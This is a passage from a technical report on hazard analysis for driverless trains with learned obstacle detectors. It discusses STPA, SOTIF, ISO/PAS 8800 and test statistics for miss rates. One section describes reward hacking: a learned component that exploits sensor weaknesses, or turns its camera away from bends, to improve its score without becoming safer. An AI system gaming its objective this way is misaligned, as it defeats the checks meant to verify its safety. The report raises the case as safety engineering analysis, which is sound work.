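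Someone therefore has to merge the four analyses, and Foreste and colleagues did not know whether anyone had planned this. The December 2025 revision of their report includes proposals from the EU's rail agency for the next phase. The teams would start from work package 8.1's standard list of hazards, compare it with the other lists and produce a consolidated hazard log. The teams would also compare their assumptions, safety requirements and failure rates.

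Comparing the assumptions behind the two lists may be as useful as comparing the hazards on them. If the remote-driving team assumed that a remote driver may use a mode other than the two that Foreste and colleagues allowed for, the hazards of switching into that mode might be missing from both lists.

Whoever merges the lists also needs enough contact with the designers to get the gaps closed, which the X2Rail-4 team did not have.

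### Looking for unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is another way to find hazards. Analysts using it treat an accident as a failure to control the system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Suzuki (2025) describes the method in four steps in *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Row 6 of the worksheet, the restart after an obstacle, illustrates these steps.

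Step 1 is to define the losses and hazards. The loss is death or injury. Suzuki's first hazard is that the train "does not maintain adequate distance from other trains or obstacles". STPA users call this a hazard, but in this report's terms it is a dangerous situation.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. In the example, an incident manager in the control centre gives the stopped train permission to continue, and the processing module then releases the stop. Video and the train's position go back to the manager, who relies on them to form a picture of what is happening on the line. STPA users call this picture a process model.

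**Step 3** is to find the unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could be dangerous. The table applies them to the manager's permission.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The manager does not let a burning train leave a tunnel after a false obstacle alarm |
| Giving the command | The manager lets the train continue while a tree is still on the line |
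| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager gives permission before some walkers have left the track |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The permission stays valid after a second obstacle appears |

**Step 4: explain how each one could happen.** Suzuki used four classes of explanation. Applied to the tree, they are:

- The manager has correct information about the tree but gives permission anyway, perhaps after confusing two stopped trains.
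- The information is wrong or incomplete. For instance, the video does not show the tree.
- The manager refuses permission, but the train receives a permission that was meant for another train.
- The train receives no permission but starts anyway.

One of Suzuki's own scenarios involves incomplete information. The control centre hears of a possible obstacle and tells a driver to slow to 70 km/h and look for it. Soon after entering the section, the driver finds a small branch and reports that it is harmless. The control centre orders a return to normal speed, but a larger object lies further along. No equipment has failed, and the driver's report is true. Suzuki suggested that the control centre should ask whether the driver had checked the whole section, and back up the spoken order with a speed limit in the train's protection system.

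The same mistake could happen with a driverless train's camera. Row 6 of the worksheet lists a clear view for the control centre as a measure, but the manager might see the branch clearly and not know about the tree. The row needs another measure, such as keeping the speed low until the train has passed the whole section where somebody reported an obstacle.

The types of unsafe control action are similar to the keywords that Foreste and colleagues used. The main difference is that they applied their keywords to the outputs of on-board software, while an STPA analyst also applies the types to people's decisions and describes the circumstances in which each command is unsafe. A bottom-up team could get part of the benefit of STPA by treating the incident manager's decisions as functions.

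STPA can also leave gaps, because the analyst considers only the commands in the diagram. In another of Suzuki's scenarios, the control centre lifts a speed limit after learning that track maintenance has finished. The maintenance crew issue none of the commands in the analysis, so the analyst would not systematically examine what they might do wrong, but could still consider a false report from them as incorrect information.

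### What rail studies have found with STPA

Suzuki studied the Tokaido Shinkansen, a Japanese high-speed line whose operator plans to introduce GoA2 from about 2028. Suzuki based the design in the thesis on public information and assumptions, so it may differ from the real one. Suzuki identified 20 control actions and 59 ways they could be unsafe, then worked out 11 detailed scenarios covering 10 of the 59.

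One of these scenarios shows how automation can remove an unwritten duty. A driver who keeps having to brake harder than usual to stop at the right place will suspect that the brakes are wearing out and report it. The automatic system also brakes harder, but it raises no alarm as long as the train stops where it should. The wear continues unnoticed until the train overruns the platform. Suzuki proposed comparing the expected braking effort with the actual effort and alerting maintenance staff when they differ too often.

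In the maintenance scenario, part of a long section has a limit of 70 km/h because of maintenance work. The control centre then sets a limit of 120 km/h on the whole section. When the work ends, the control centre uses a command that removes all limits from that part, including the 120 km/h limit. The command works as designed, and trains then run through that part at normal speed.

Suzuki argued that failure-based methods often miss scenarios like these. This is plausible for the speed limits, because no function fails. But Suzuki did not apply a failure-based method to the same system, so the thesis does not show what such a method would have missed. Some of the other scenarios begin with something going wrong. In one, the automatic braking for a station does not activate, and the driver notices too late. An analyst using the keyword *omission* could well have found that scenario.

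Yokoyama (2026), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to the Superconductive Maglev System*, compared two versions of a driverless Japanese magnetic-levitation train, one in which a conductor can intervene in an emergency and one in which the conductor has no part in controlling the train. A conductor who can intervene adds redundancy but also creates new risks. The conductor and the control room operator may each expect the other to act. The conductor, isolated in the cabin, may also make wrong assumptions because the conductor and the operator have different information.

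A team that wants to count a GoA3 attendant as a barrier against collisions also has to consider what the attendant could do wrong and add those hazards to its list. Otherwise, its analysis would include the benefit of having someone aboard but not the new risks.

The two MIT theses are not independent evidence for STPA. John Thomas, whose method of building scenarios Suzuki used, supervised both, and Central Japan Railway Company, which plans to automate the Tokaido Shinkansen, supported both authors' studies. Their scenarios are still just as useful, since engineers can check each one against the design. But these shared ties are a reason to want a comparison by somebody else before concluding that STPA finds more than other methods.

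Aantjes (2022), in *System reliability analysis of interactions between ETCS, train drivers and dispatchers*, made such a comparison at Delft University of Technology. The thesis covers a Dutch procedure for combining two trains that arrive from opposite directions, with drivers aboard. Aantjes compared STPA with failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), in which analysts list how each part or step can fail and rate the consequences. The results were:

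| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| STPA | 8 control actions, 27 unsafe control actions, 70 loss scenarios |
| FMECA | 4 issues |

The totals of 70 and 4 are not directly comparable because they count different things. A loss scenario is one possible explanation of an unsafe control action, and each action had 2.6 on average. If the same missing message could lead to five unsafe actions, an STPA analyst might record five scenarios, while an FMECA table might list it as one issue. The study was also about reliability, including train delays, so the totals do not show how many ways of causing a collision each method found.

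The kinds of problem are more informative than the totals. With STPA, Aantjes found missing or inadequate feedback, drivers and dispatchers who misunderstood the situation, and flaws in the procedure. A team that examined only equipment failures could easily overlook these problems.

A fair comparison of two methods would give two equally experienced teams the same description of the system and the same number of hours. Someone else would then merge the duplicates and count the distinct problems that require a change to the design or the procedure. They should also record which problems only one team found, because a method with a shorter list can still be worth using if it finds problems the other misses.

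In the Delft study, Aantjes had a written procedure for combining trains. Foreste and colleagues had no such procedure when they looked for coupling hazards in the European analysis, so some of the hazards they missed may be due to the missing description and not to the bottom-up method. An STPA analyst without that description would also have struggled to draw the control structure.

Aantjes recommended using STPA for complex systems with several controllers, with help from someone experienced in the method. According to the thesis, a disadvantage of STPA is that it identifies hazards without estimating how likely or serious they are. A rail team would therefore have to enter the hazards in its worksheet and rate them there. To limit the work, the team could first apply STPA to operations in which people and machines share control, such as restarting, coupling and handing over to a remote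 driver.

### Simulators and past accidents

The methods above depend on what analysts can think of. A team can also run experienced drivers through the worksheet's situations in a simulator. Whenever a driver does something that no row would require of the automated driver, the team has a candidate for a new row. For example, a driver might slow down because a car is approaching a level crossing too fast, although the track is still clear.

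Simulations can also include staff outside the cab, as the Dutch simulation of GoA2 trains did. But drivers can respond only to what the simulator reproduces, so if it has no smells or realistic jolts, the team will not find out how drivers use them.

Past accidents are another source of ideas. A team could use a program like Hadj-Mabrouk's to find past cases that resemble a row in its worksheet, then check whether any of them ended in an accident the team has not listed.

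Even one old scenario can reveal a gap in the list. In the terminus collision from Hadj-Mabrouk's collection, the control centre switched to a reserve autopilot that still had an old route in its memory. None of the worksheet's ten rows covers a switch to a reserve computer, so the team should add this as an operating mode and ask what happens if the reserve has outdated information about obstacles or routes. This would add a circumstance that nobody had considered, though the kind of accident would not be new.

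Accident records are less helpful for hazards that come with new technology. Main-line railways have little experience of running without a driver, so a program that learns from their accidents will mostly suggest hazards that driverless trains share with trains that have drivers.

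## What the analysis can and cannot say about a learned component

Row 4 of the worksheet, an obstacle that perception does not report in time, is worded without reference to any technology, so it applies equally to a human lookout, a rule-based program and a neural network trained on images. The accidents, dangerous situations and well-worded system hazards therefore remain valid when the obstacle detector is a learned component.

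### What does not depend on how a function is built

*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting from what an observer outside the vehicle could see going wrong. In its example, a driverless car drifts into the opposite lane, where it may hit an oncoming car. The paper lists nine kinds of internal malfunction that could cause the drift, from inaccurate lane detection to a defective wheel. An analyst who starts from the drift examines the crash once instead of nine times.

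The savings are large because an analyst would otherwise have to combine every malfunction with every traffic scene. An earlier project produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios this way for one limited use of a driverless vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues replaced the malfunctions with six main deviations: missing or improper acceleration, braking and change of direction. A train does not steer, so four remain. For an automated driver with, say, 200 malfunctions and 50 scenes, the combinations fall from 10,000 to 200.

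The four deviations do not cover everything a train driver does. A missing horn signal, for example, does not change the train's motion, so a rail team would have to add sounds, doors and messages to the list.

A neural network can fail internally in more ways than anyone could list, but the train can still move only in the ways it could under a human driver. Analysing hazards from the train's visible behaviour is therefore more useful when the component is learned.

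The difficulties begin with what a row leaves open. The table lists seven problems with a learned obstacle detector.

| Problem | What the PHA captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully define "obstacle" | A minimum size and a list of things to detect | Dangerous things that nobody listed |
| The detector is intact but not good enough | The missed obstacle and its severity | The scenes in which the detector misses it |
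| Errors cluster in certain conditions | That a report may be absent, late or wrong | When this happens, and how often |
| The train leaves its operational design domain | The hazard of continuing as normal | Whether the train can tell that it has left |
| Developers retrain the detector | Hazards that apply to every version | The errors of the new version |
| People trust the detector too much | Wrong decisions by staff, if they are inside the boundary | How trust changes over months of use |
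| The detector meets its training objective in an unwanted way | The effect on the train | The shortcut the detector has learned |

### No complete definition of an obstacle

Engineers usually judge a component's behaviour against its specification. A learned component has a set of training examples instead. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that such a set is always incomplete. It also discusses an argument that some perception tasks cannot be specified at all. People seem to recognise a category such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, so no list of rules would fully describe it.

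"Obstacle" is an even wider category. In the European use cases, perception is also expected to detect a fire on an embankment, flooding, a broken or buckled rail and damage to the overhead line. The danger can also be that something is missing, such as ground that a flood has washed away from under the rails. More data would help, but according to Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026), railways lack open, standardised datasets that adequately cover rare, safety-critical events.

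This limit lies partly in the PHA itself, because a team that cannot say what counts as an obstacle cannot always tell whether the hazard in row 4 has occurred. Even a partial definition, such as Salay and colleagues' example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, lets engineers filter out some false detections.

The 50-centimetre working definition from the European use cases is useful in the same way. A detector judged by it fails if it misses a sofa on the track, even if no training picture showed a sofa and nobody anticipated one. The definition does not cover floods, broken rails or missing ground, so these need their own rows in the analysis.

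### When nothing is broken

A *functional insufficiency* is dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing has broken but the function as built is not good enough for the situation. The term comes from the car industry, whose standard for such problems is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. For example, a specification is insufficient if it omits how to handle an uncommon road sign, and performance is insufficient if a radar's range is too short.

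Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a field trial of a GoA4 train that used stereo cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The detector missed obstacles mainly in distant or crowded scenes. It also gave false alarms for people standing behind the platform line and for trains on adjacent tracks. Replacing a faulty part would not correct these errors.

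Row 4 covers the missed obstacles because it describes what perception does not report, whatever the reason. In a PHA worked down from accidents, the limit therefore comes later, in finding the scenes and circumstances that cause the errors, which ISO 21448 calls *triggering conditions*.

Graubohm and colleagues warned that an analysis limited to functional safety, which deals with malfunctions, leaves hazards due to performance limits and foreseeable misuse unidentified. Foreste and colleagues set out to find hazards caused by "failures" of three modules. An analyst who took "failure" to mean a fault could overlook the case where a detector with no fault misses a distant person. To avoid this, a project can define a failure as any output that does not meet the requirement, whether or not there is a fault.

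### When the errors happen, and how often

Keywords such as "omission" and "incorrect" fit a learned component quite well. Salay and colleagues argued that a fault in such a component can only increase its error rate, which means more incorrect outputs for some inputs. Most other software fails in the same way, so they saw no need for a different kind of failure analysis.

The keyword "omission" fits both a broken camera cable and a learned detector that misses a fallen tree, but the two failures need different measures. A broken cable cuts off the camera in every scene, and a self-test can find it. The detector fails only for some inputs. It may find a thousand fallen trees and miss one in the shadow of a bridge. A spare cable would not prevent that miss, so the team might need pictures of shaded track, a different kind of sensor or a lower speed near bridges.

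The PHA can include some of this information if the team splits row 4 by conditions, such as fog, low sun and crowded stations. Before anyone has built a detector, the team can only guess at these conditions from experience with similar sensors. Later testing will have to measure how often the detector fails in each one, and the team should leave room in the worksheet for the results. If row 4 had a single failure rate, nobody would notice that a detector works well on clear days but badly in fog.

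### Outside the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the automated system is meant to work. A team can easily write a hazard for leaving the ODD, such as *automated driver continues at normal speed after conditions have left the ODD*. The ten-row worksheet has no such entry and should have one.

It is harder to make sure the train can detect when it is outside the ODD. Suppose the ODD excludes snow deep enough to cover the rails. A driver would see that the rails had disappeared and might slow down. A network trained only on pictures without snow still produces an output for every picture, and the output may not indicate that the picture was unusual.

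One remedy is *out-of-distribution detection*, a check for inputs unlike the training data. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes safe.trAIn, a German project that developed a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer considered reliable out-of-distribution detection necessary, but the project could not show that it had dealt with the detector's unreliability in rare cases.

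A condition can also be inside the ODD but missing from the training data. If the ODD allows rain at night but every rainy training image shows daytime, the train is permitted to run in conditions its detector was not trained on. Finding such gaps requires comparing the ODD with the data, which is impossible until the data exist. The PHA therefore records the hazard, and later work has to ensure that the detector or a monitor recognises the condition.

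Zeller and Schnitzer considered an inadequate operational design domain (ODD) a major safety concern for the entire development. Copying an ODD from another industry would not work because, as they noted, fog and heavy rain matter to a regional train but generally not to an autonomous vehicle inside a factory.

### Retraining changes the component

Suppose developers retrain the detector to reduce false alarms for people behind the platform line. The new version raises fewer alarms, but it may also miss someone who has just stepped over the line. The hazard list is still valid because row 4 still applies, but the old test results no longer describe the detector on the train.

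Even retraining on the same data can produce a different component, because training can settle on a different solution. According to Salay and colleagues, this makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Reuse is harder still for components that continue to learn in service, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a separate category of problem.

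Retraining the detector does not usually require the team to reopen the PHA, but later work has to show that each new version is safe. The team does have to reopen the PHA if retraining gives the detector a new function, because this can create a new hazard. For example, a detector trained to recognise harmless objects that the train is allowed to hit could report a dangerous object as harmless. The hazard log should state which version of the detector each piece of evidence concerns.

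### People who rely on the detector

Salay and colleagues described drivers who stop monitoring a car's steering because they think the assistance system is smarter than it is. This misplaced trust, like the loss of skill mentioned earlier, can cause harm without a malfunction. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defined a hazard in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, so Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition.

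On a driverless railway, the incident manager may be the one who trusts the equipment too much. If the detector has been right for months, the manager may stop studying the video before letting a train continue. Frequent false alarms can have the same effect by making the manager distrust the detector. A manager who clears a false alarm at the same platform every morning may also clear the alarm when somebody has fallen onto the track.

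If the team chose the narrow system boundary, the limit here lies in the PHA, because that boundary leaves out the manager's decisions. Estimating how quickly managers will stop checking the video requires simulations and observation in service.

### Meeting the training objective in an unwanted way

Some learned components are trained by trial and error, with rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. Salay and colleagues imagined a car that is penalized for driving too close to others. It learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they don't detect the short distance, and it avoids the penalty without keeping farther away.

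Something similar could happen with a train whose perception system controls its own zoom camera. If developers penalise every late obstacle report but forget to penalise obstacles that the system never reports, the system could improve its score by pointing the camera away from bends, where obstacles tend to appear late, even though it would miss more of them.

Row 4 covers the result even if nobody foresees the trick. Salay and colleagues also thought the existing guidelines cover such hazards, because engineers can trace them to a fault in the reward. The limit is therefore in the later work of designing and checking the training objective.

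The PHA team can help by wording hazards in terms of the railway rather than the detector's records. If the hazard were worded as "perception makes a late report", turning the camera away from bends would appear to reduce it. With row 4's wording, which depends on the train's stopping distance, the team can still identify the danger.

### Was the analysis ever meant to look inside?

Defenders of the PHA can reply that it is meant to establish which behaviour would be dangerous before anyone has chosen the technology, and that most of these complaints concern tasks outside that purpose. Nobody expects the PHA of a conventional railway to explain how a driver's brain recognises a cow, or to predict which cow the driver will fail to notice. Engineers can use other methods to study how a component works once it exists.

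Nolte and colleagues argued for this division of work in automated driving. In their view, many of the difficulties blamed on AI come from operating in an open world, where no developer can foresee every situation. A program with written rules has the same problem. They recommended that teams first analyse the vehicle's behaviour without reference to any technology. Separate analyses of broken parts, functional insufficiencies and AI can then start from the same results.

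In one hypothetical example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The dangerous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed too high to brake in time. The underlying problem is that the specification left out hidden areas where a pedestrian might be, which would be a mistake with any technology. Only the next step concerns AI specifically, by requiring the training data to contain labelled hidden areas. The analysis derives this requirement for the neural network's training data from the car's visible behaviour, without anyone examining the inside of the network.

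This reply is strong and deals with most of the seven problems. It is weaker when a detector behaves acceptably on each train but creates a danger that nobody would derive from the list of accidents.

Suppose a railway installs a retrained detector on all its trains overnight. The next morning, low sun casts long shadows across the tracks, and the detector mistakes them for people. Sixty trains stop within a few minutes, as they should when someone is on the line. The control centre has enough staff to examine two incidents at a time. After clearing forty false alarms, a tired manager checks a picture of a real person too quickly and clears it, and the train restarts towards that person.

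An analyst working down from "train hits a person" would find the restart hazard in row 6, but would probably picture one stopped train and a manager with time to look. The danger here is that many trains make the same error at once and send the control centre far more requests than it can check. Human drivers rarely all make the same error at once. Ordinary software shared by a fleet could, but its developers may be better able to predict which scenes will cause trouble.

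A detector that works well can also create a danger. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety argument templates for autonomous systems, raised the possibility that others change their behaviour when they know a system is autonomous. On a railway, people living near the line may notice that driverless trains stop whenever someone is on the track, and begin to cross wherever they like. Someone could then step out 400 metres ahead of a train travelling at 160 km/h, too close for it to stop. An analysis that looks only for errors by the automated driver would miss this danger, because the person's behaviour creates it even when the driver works correctly.

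Looking inside the neural network would not have revealed either danger, so the defenders are right that a PHA can stop at the component's boundary. But considering only one train at one moment would be a mistake. For each row, the team can also ask what would happen if every train behaved this way at once, and what people would do if they came to expect the behaviour, even when it is correct.

The team should also return to the hazard list after trials. Bloomfield and colleagues expected simulations, or even operation after deployment, to reveal hazardous situations the original analysis had missed.

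### Extending the analysis into the component

Some researchers have tried to apply hazard analysis to the learned component itself. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called HILLS, based on the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). HAZOP is a technique from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process.

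HILLS divides a system into three levels: the system as a whole, the development of its learned component, and the inside of that component. Qi and colleagues tried it on an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. The vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to detect and locate objects, then plans its path. They divided the three levels into eleven parts. The table gives one entry from each level.

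| Level | Part | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic path | No data from the sensor | Acoustic guidance system |
| Development | Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | A person makes a mistake | Check labels against what is really there |
| Inside the network | Extracting features from the image | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs | Wrong settings | Use explanation tools to locate the problem |

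Consequences at the two lower levels are called *latent hazards* because they cannot cause an accident directly. A wrong label does no harm until the vehicle acts on an error that results from it. Some guide words have new meanings. "Less", which can mean too little water in a chemical plant, here means too little data. Other guide words were added, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

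The development level is the most useful for a rail team. Suppose the people who labelled the training pictures marked everyone standing on the track but overlooked people lying down. Prompted by "wrong label", the team would ask about this omission and link the answer to row 4. An ordinary PHA would not lead anyone to examine the labelling instructions.

The analysis is less convincing at the level inside the network. "Wrong outputs" could apply to almost any network, and the entry does not specify the scenes where they would occur. A rail team would still not know whether to expect them in fog or at a crowded platform.

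Linking the levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues connected entries that share a guide word, but noted that this works only if the experts choose identical words. They also tried a network of probabilities, with made-up values, but left open how to use it in practice. Their underwater case shows that a team can fill in the tables, but they did not compare the results with those of an ordinary HAZOP, so it is unclear how much the extra levels add.

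HILLS covers the causes of errors within the component and its development. SOTIF analysis covers the outside conditions that expose those errors, which is closer to what row 4 leaves open. In the European trial, a distant scene was a triggering condition for a missed obstacle, and a person behind the platform line was the condition for one of the false alarms. If nobody had told the developers where the danger zone ends, the specification was insufficient and the zone needs a better definition. If they knew but the detector could not judge the person's position accurately, its performance was insufficient and the detector needs to be improved.

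ISO 21448 divides hazardous scenarios into known and unknown ones and aims to reduce both. A PHA worksheet can list only the known ones. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes several ways to search for unknown ones, including fault trees combined with event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an event. Another study used STPA to find dangerous commands in a lane-keeping system and examine the system's insufficiencies under various triggering conditions. A rail team that has already used STPA for restarts could extend its diagrams to the detector.

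Bloomfield and colleagues set out what a team would have to prove about its hazard analysis. Their template has six claims. Three concern what goes into the analysis: suitable risk criteria, an appropriate process and qualified people. The others are that the team has found all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls.

For each claim, they listed reasons to doubt it, which they call *defeaters*, with possible responses. One defeater is that the likelihood of failures in a learned component is hard to quantify. The team might respond by assuming the worst case, or by gaining experience through a limited initial deployment.

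They thought it was relatively easy to justify that a list of accident categories is complete, but harder to do this for hazards that depend on what a particular system does. The sixty stopped trains and the residents crossing the line fit this pattern, because both hazards lead to accidents that were already on the list. A team using the template has to explain why it believes there are no more such hazards, but still has to find them itself.

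### What standards have added since 2017

Salay and colleagues examined the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. The standard assumed that engineers could fully specify a component and check each step of its development against that specification. They counted 75 software development techniques in it, 34 of which applied to individual components. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to learned components at all. For instance, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a neural network. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard require techniques according to their purpose, such as making the software easier to understand.

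They also advised against using a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, because such a network has no stable parts that engineers can examine separately. In the collision example, a network that turned images directly into braking requests would produce no obstacle report to check, so rows 4 and 5 of the worksheet would merge into "no braking for an obstacle". The PHA would remain valid, but engineers would have one fewer place to test or monitor the system.

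The car industry has since filled some of these gaps. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which it says addresses the risk from "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in vehicles. It therefore covers a detector that is not broken but does not perform well enough.

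According to Zeller and Schnitzer, ISO/PAS 8800 has four phases: choosing and designing the AI system, specifying and collecting data, analysing the system's safety, and testing it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources for the component's safety requirements, including a definition of the possible inputs and any functional insufficiencies that appear in operation. Developers thus have a reason to change the requirements when the detector meets an unforeseen scene.

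ISO/PAS 8800 does not replace a PHA. Nolte and colleagues pointed out that it assumes a team has already analysed the whole system and written requirements for it, and that it does not explain how to connect these to the analysis of the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly criticises it for relying on someone having already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. By February 2026, ISO had marked the document as due for revision (status code 90.92).

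Rail standards give less guidance on learned components. Zeller and Schnitzer found that EN 50126 does not yet address their development, and that EN 50716, the 2023 standard for railway software, discusses them only abstractly in an annex. In a presentation, safe.trAIn (2025) listed the absence of a rail safety standard for AI-based perception among the main obstacles to building dependable systems.

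The project therefore made its own list of 22 AI safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels and data that change over time. It has much the same purpose as Ericson's checklists of energy sources. Zeller and Schnitzer did not claim the list was complete, and advised other projects to add concerns specific to their own use.

One of their decisions shows why this is necessary. They set aside the concern that the meaning of "obstacle" might change, because they assumed that the obstacles a train has to detect would not change much. Their example was that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is true, but trains can run for decades, and the vehicles driven over or left on level crossings may look quite different by the end of that time. A team using the list should add a date for reviewing its definition of an obstacle.

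## Gathering evidence that a learned component controls the hazard

Before a team can mark row 4 of the worksheet as controlled, it needs evidence that the detector reports obstacles early enough and almost never misses one. Row 4 specifies the minimum distance at which the detector must report an obstacle, but not how many obstacles it may miss.

### A requirement that a detector can fail

Suppose the detector is for a freight train that runs at up to 80 km/h. With the braking figures used earlier, the train needs about 400 metres to stop after perception reports an obstacle. If perception takes one second to produce that report, the train covers another 22 metres, so the detector has to recognise the obstacle from about 420 metres away.

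The tolerable number of misses depends on the tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR). A detector can miss an obstacle only when there is one, so the team also has to estimate how often the train meets one. If no other barrier helps:

tolerable share of missed obstacles = TFFR ÷ obstacles met per hour

| How often the train meets an obstacle | Tolerable misses at 1E-7 per hour | Tolerable misses at 1E-9 per hour |
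|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Twice a day | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 83 million |

The first row uses the illustrative figure from the hazard rating. The second uses an assumption by researchers in Bremen, who also counted occasions when the camera images are degraded. Their risk assessment appears below. The two rows differ by a factor of more than 800, so a team that has not counted obstacles on its own line does not know how good its detector has to be.

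With the first row and a TFFR of 1E-7, the requirement could read: *at speeds up to 80 km/h, perception reports at least 999 of every 1,000 objects of 50 by 50 centimetres or more on the train's path, each within one second of the object coming within 420 metres.* A late report counts as a miss.

The detector also has to meet the requirement in each condition that the operational design domain (ODD) allows. Suppose it misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 20 in fog, and 1% of obstacles appear in fog. On average it misses about 1 in 1,700, which meets the requirement. But if the railway moves the trains to a foggier valley, that average no longer applies. With a separate figure for fog, the railway could see the problem in advance and slow the trains when visibility is poor.

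### Why a rate per image is not a rate per hour

Developers often measure a detector's errors per image. A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If an obstacle were always in view and the detector missed it in 1% of images, it would produce 360 misses an hour. Most hours have no obstacle, so this figure cannot be compared with a TFFR.

In the example, the detector also has one second, or ten images, to detect each obstacle, and detecting it in one image could be enough for a report. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten images is 0.01^10, or 1E-20. With one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the hazard rate is 1E-24 per hour, far lower than any TFFR requires.

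Now suppose the misses have a common cause. In 1% of encounters, fog hides the obstacle in all ten images, and in the rest the detector makes no errors. The error rate per image is still 1%, but the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten images is now also 1%. The hazard rate is then 1E-6 per hour, ten times the target of 1E-7.

Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, but there is good reason to expect their misses to be strongly correlated. At 80 km/h, the train moves only 2.2 metres between images, so a tree in the shadow of a bridge is still in shadow in the next image. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 obstacles can never be recognised by the detector, and that its misses on the rest are independent. The chance of missing an obstacle is then about 1 in 1,000, however many images the camera takes. A faster camera would reduce only the independent misses, which already add little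 to that chance.

The team should count misses per obstacle rather than per image, because a thousand images of the same tree on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one image. The count should cover the period from when the obstacle comes within range until the last moment a report would still be in time.

### How much testing would be enough

If a detector finds every obstacle in *n* independent encounters, then by a common rule of thumb its true miss rate is below 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. To support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, the team needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or about 4,700 in total if the detector misses one. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 encounters without a miss.

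Waiting for these encounters in normal service would take a long time. Zeller and Schnitzer mention running a detector in "shadow mode", in which it processes real scenes during normal operation. The fleet of 500 trains from the earlier example runs 2.5 million hours and would meet about 250 obstacles a year, so it would need 12 years to meet 3,000. If developers retrain the detector during that time, they have to start counting again, unless they recorded the images and can run the new version on them.

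A team can collect encounters faster by placing objects on a test track. This helps them check range and delay, but engineers choose the objects, so the tests mostly cover what they already expected. The team also has to keep test encounters separate from training encounters. If pictures of the same fallen tree appear in both sets, a good result may only mean that the detector has learned to recognize that tree.

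### Turning safety concerns into checks

Because testing alone would require so many encounters, the safe.trAIn project looked for evidence that the known weaknesses of learned components were under control. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A team selects the concerns relevant to its system, divides each into goals, and writes pass-or-fail requirements. The team then takes measurements and makes corrections until the detector meets those requirements.

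They demonstrated the method on the part of the system that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. This matters for row 4, because perception has to locate the track to determine whether an object is on it. The table lists some of their requirements.

| Concern | Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data labels | A sound labelling process | The people who label the images pass a test on the guidelines |
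| Inaccurate data labels | A measured effect of wrong labels | A network trained on deliberately altered labels performs almost as well as one trained on accurate labels |
| Problems with synthetic data | Similar performance on real and artificial images | The difference in score stays below a set limit |
| Lack of robustness | Good performance in every condition in the ODD | The score exceeds a set limit for each condition |

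The first requirement is harder to meet than it looks. One person might label only the metal rails as "track", while another includes the sleepers and ballast. Schnitzer and colleagues worried more about systematic labelling errors like this than about random ones, because a network can often learn well despite random errors.

For robustness, they listed sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or drops on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. Real pictures of these conditions are scarce, so they proposed altering existing pictures, for example by changing the brightness. They could not show that the list was complete, so they also wanted a search for unknown conditions. They left out deliberate attacks on the images, which the project's risk analysis had judged very unlikely.

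The method makes it much clearer what a team has to check, but Schnitzer and colleagues left most of the limits for experts in safety, AI and railways to set. They also acknowledged that addressing all the concerns would not give the probability that the system causes harm. A detector could therefore meet every requirement without anyone knowing whether it misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

The choice of score can widen this gap. The score used was the area of overlap between the track the network marks and the real track, divided by the total area the two cover. Track 400 metres away is only a fortieth as wide in the image as track 10 metres away, so a network could miss the track at the distance where the train has to start braking and still get a high score. For row 4, the team would need a separate score for distant track.

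### What safe.trAIn could not show

The table groups the project's 22 concerns by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer proposed for each.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
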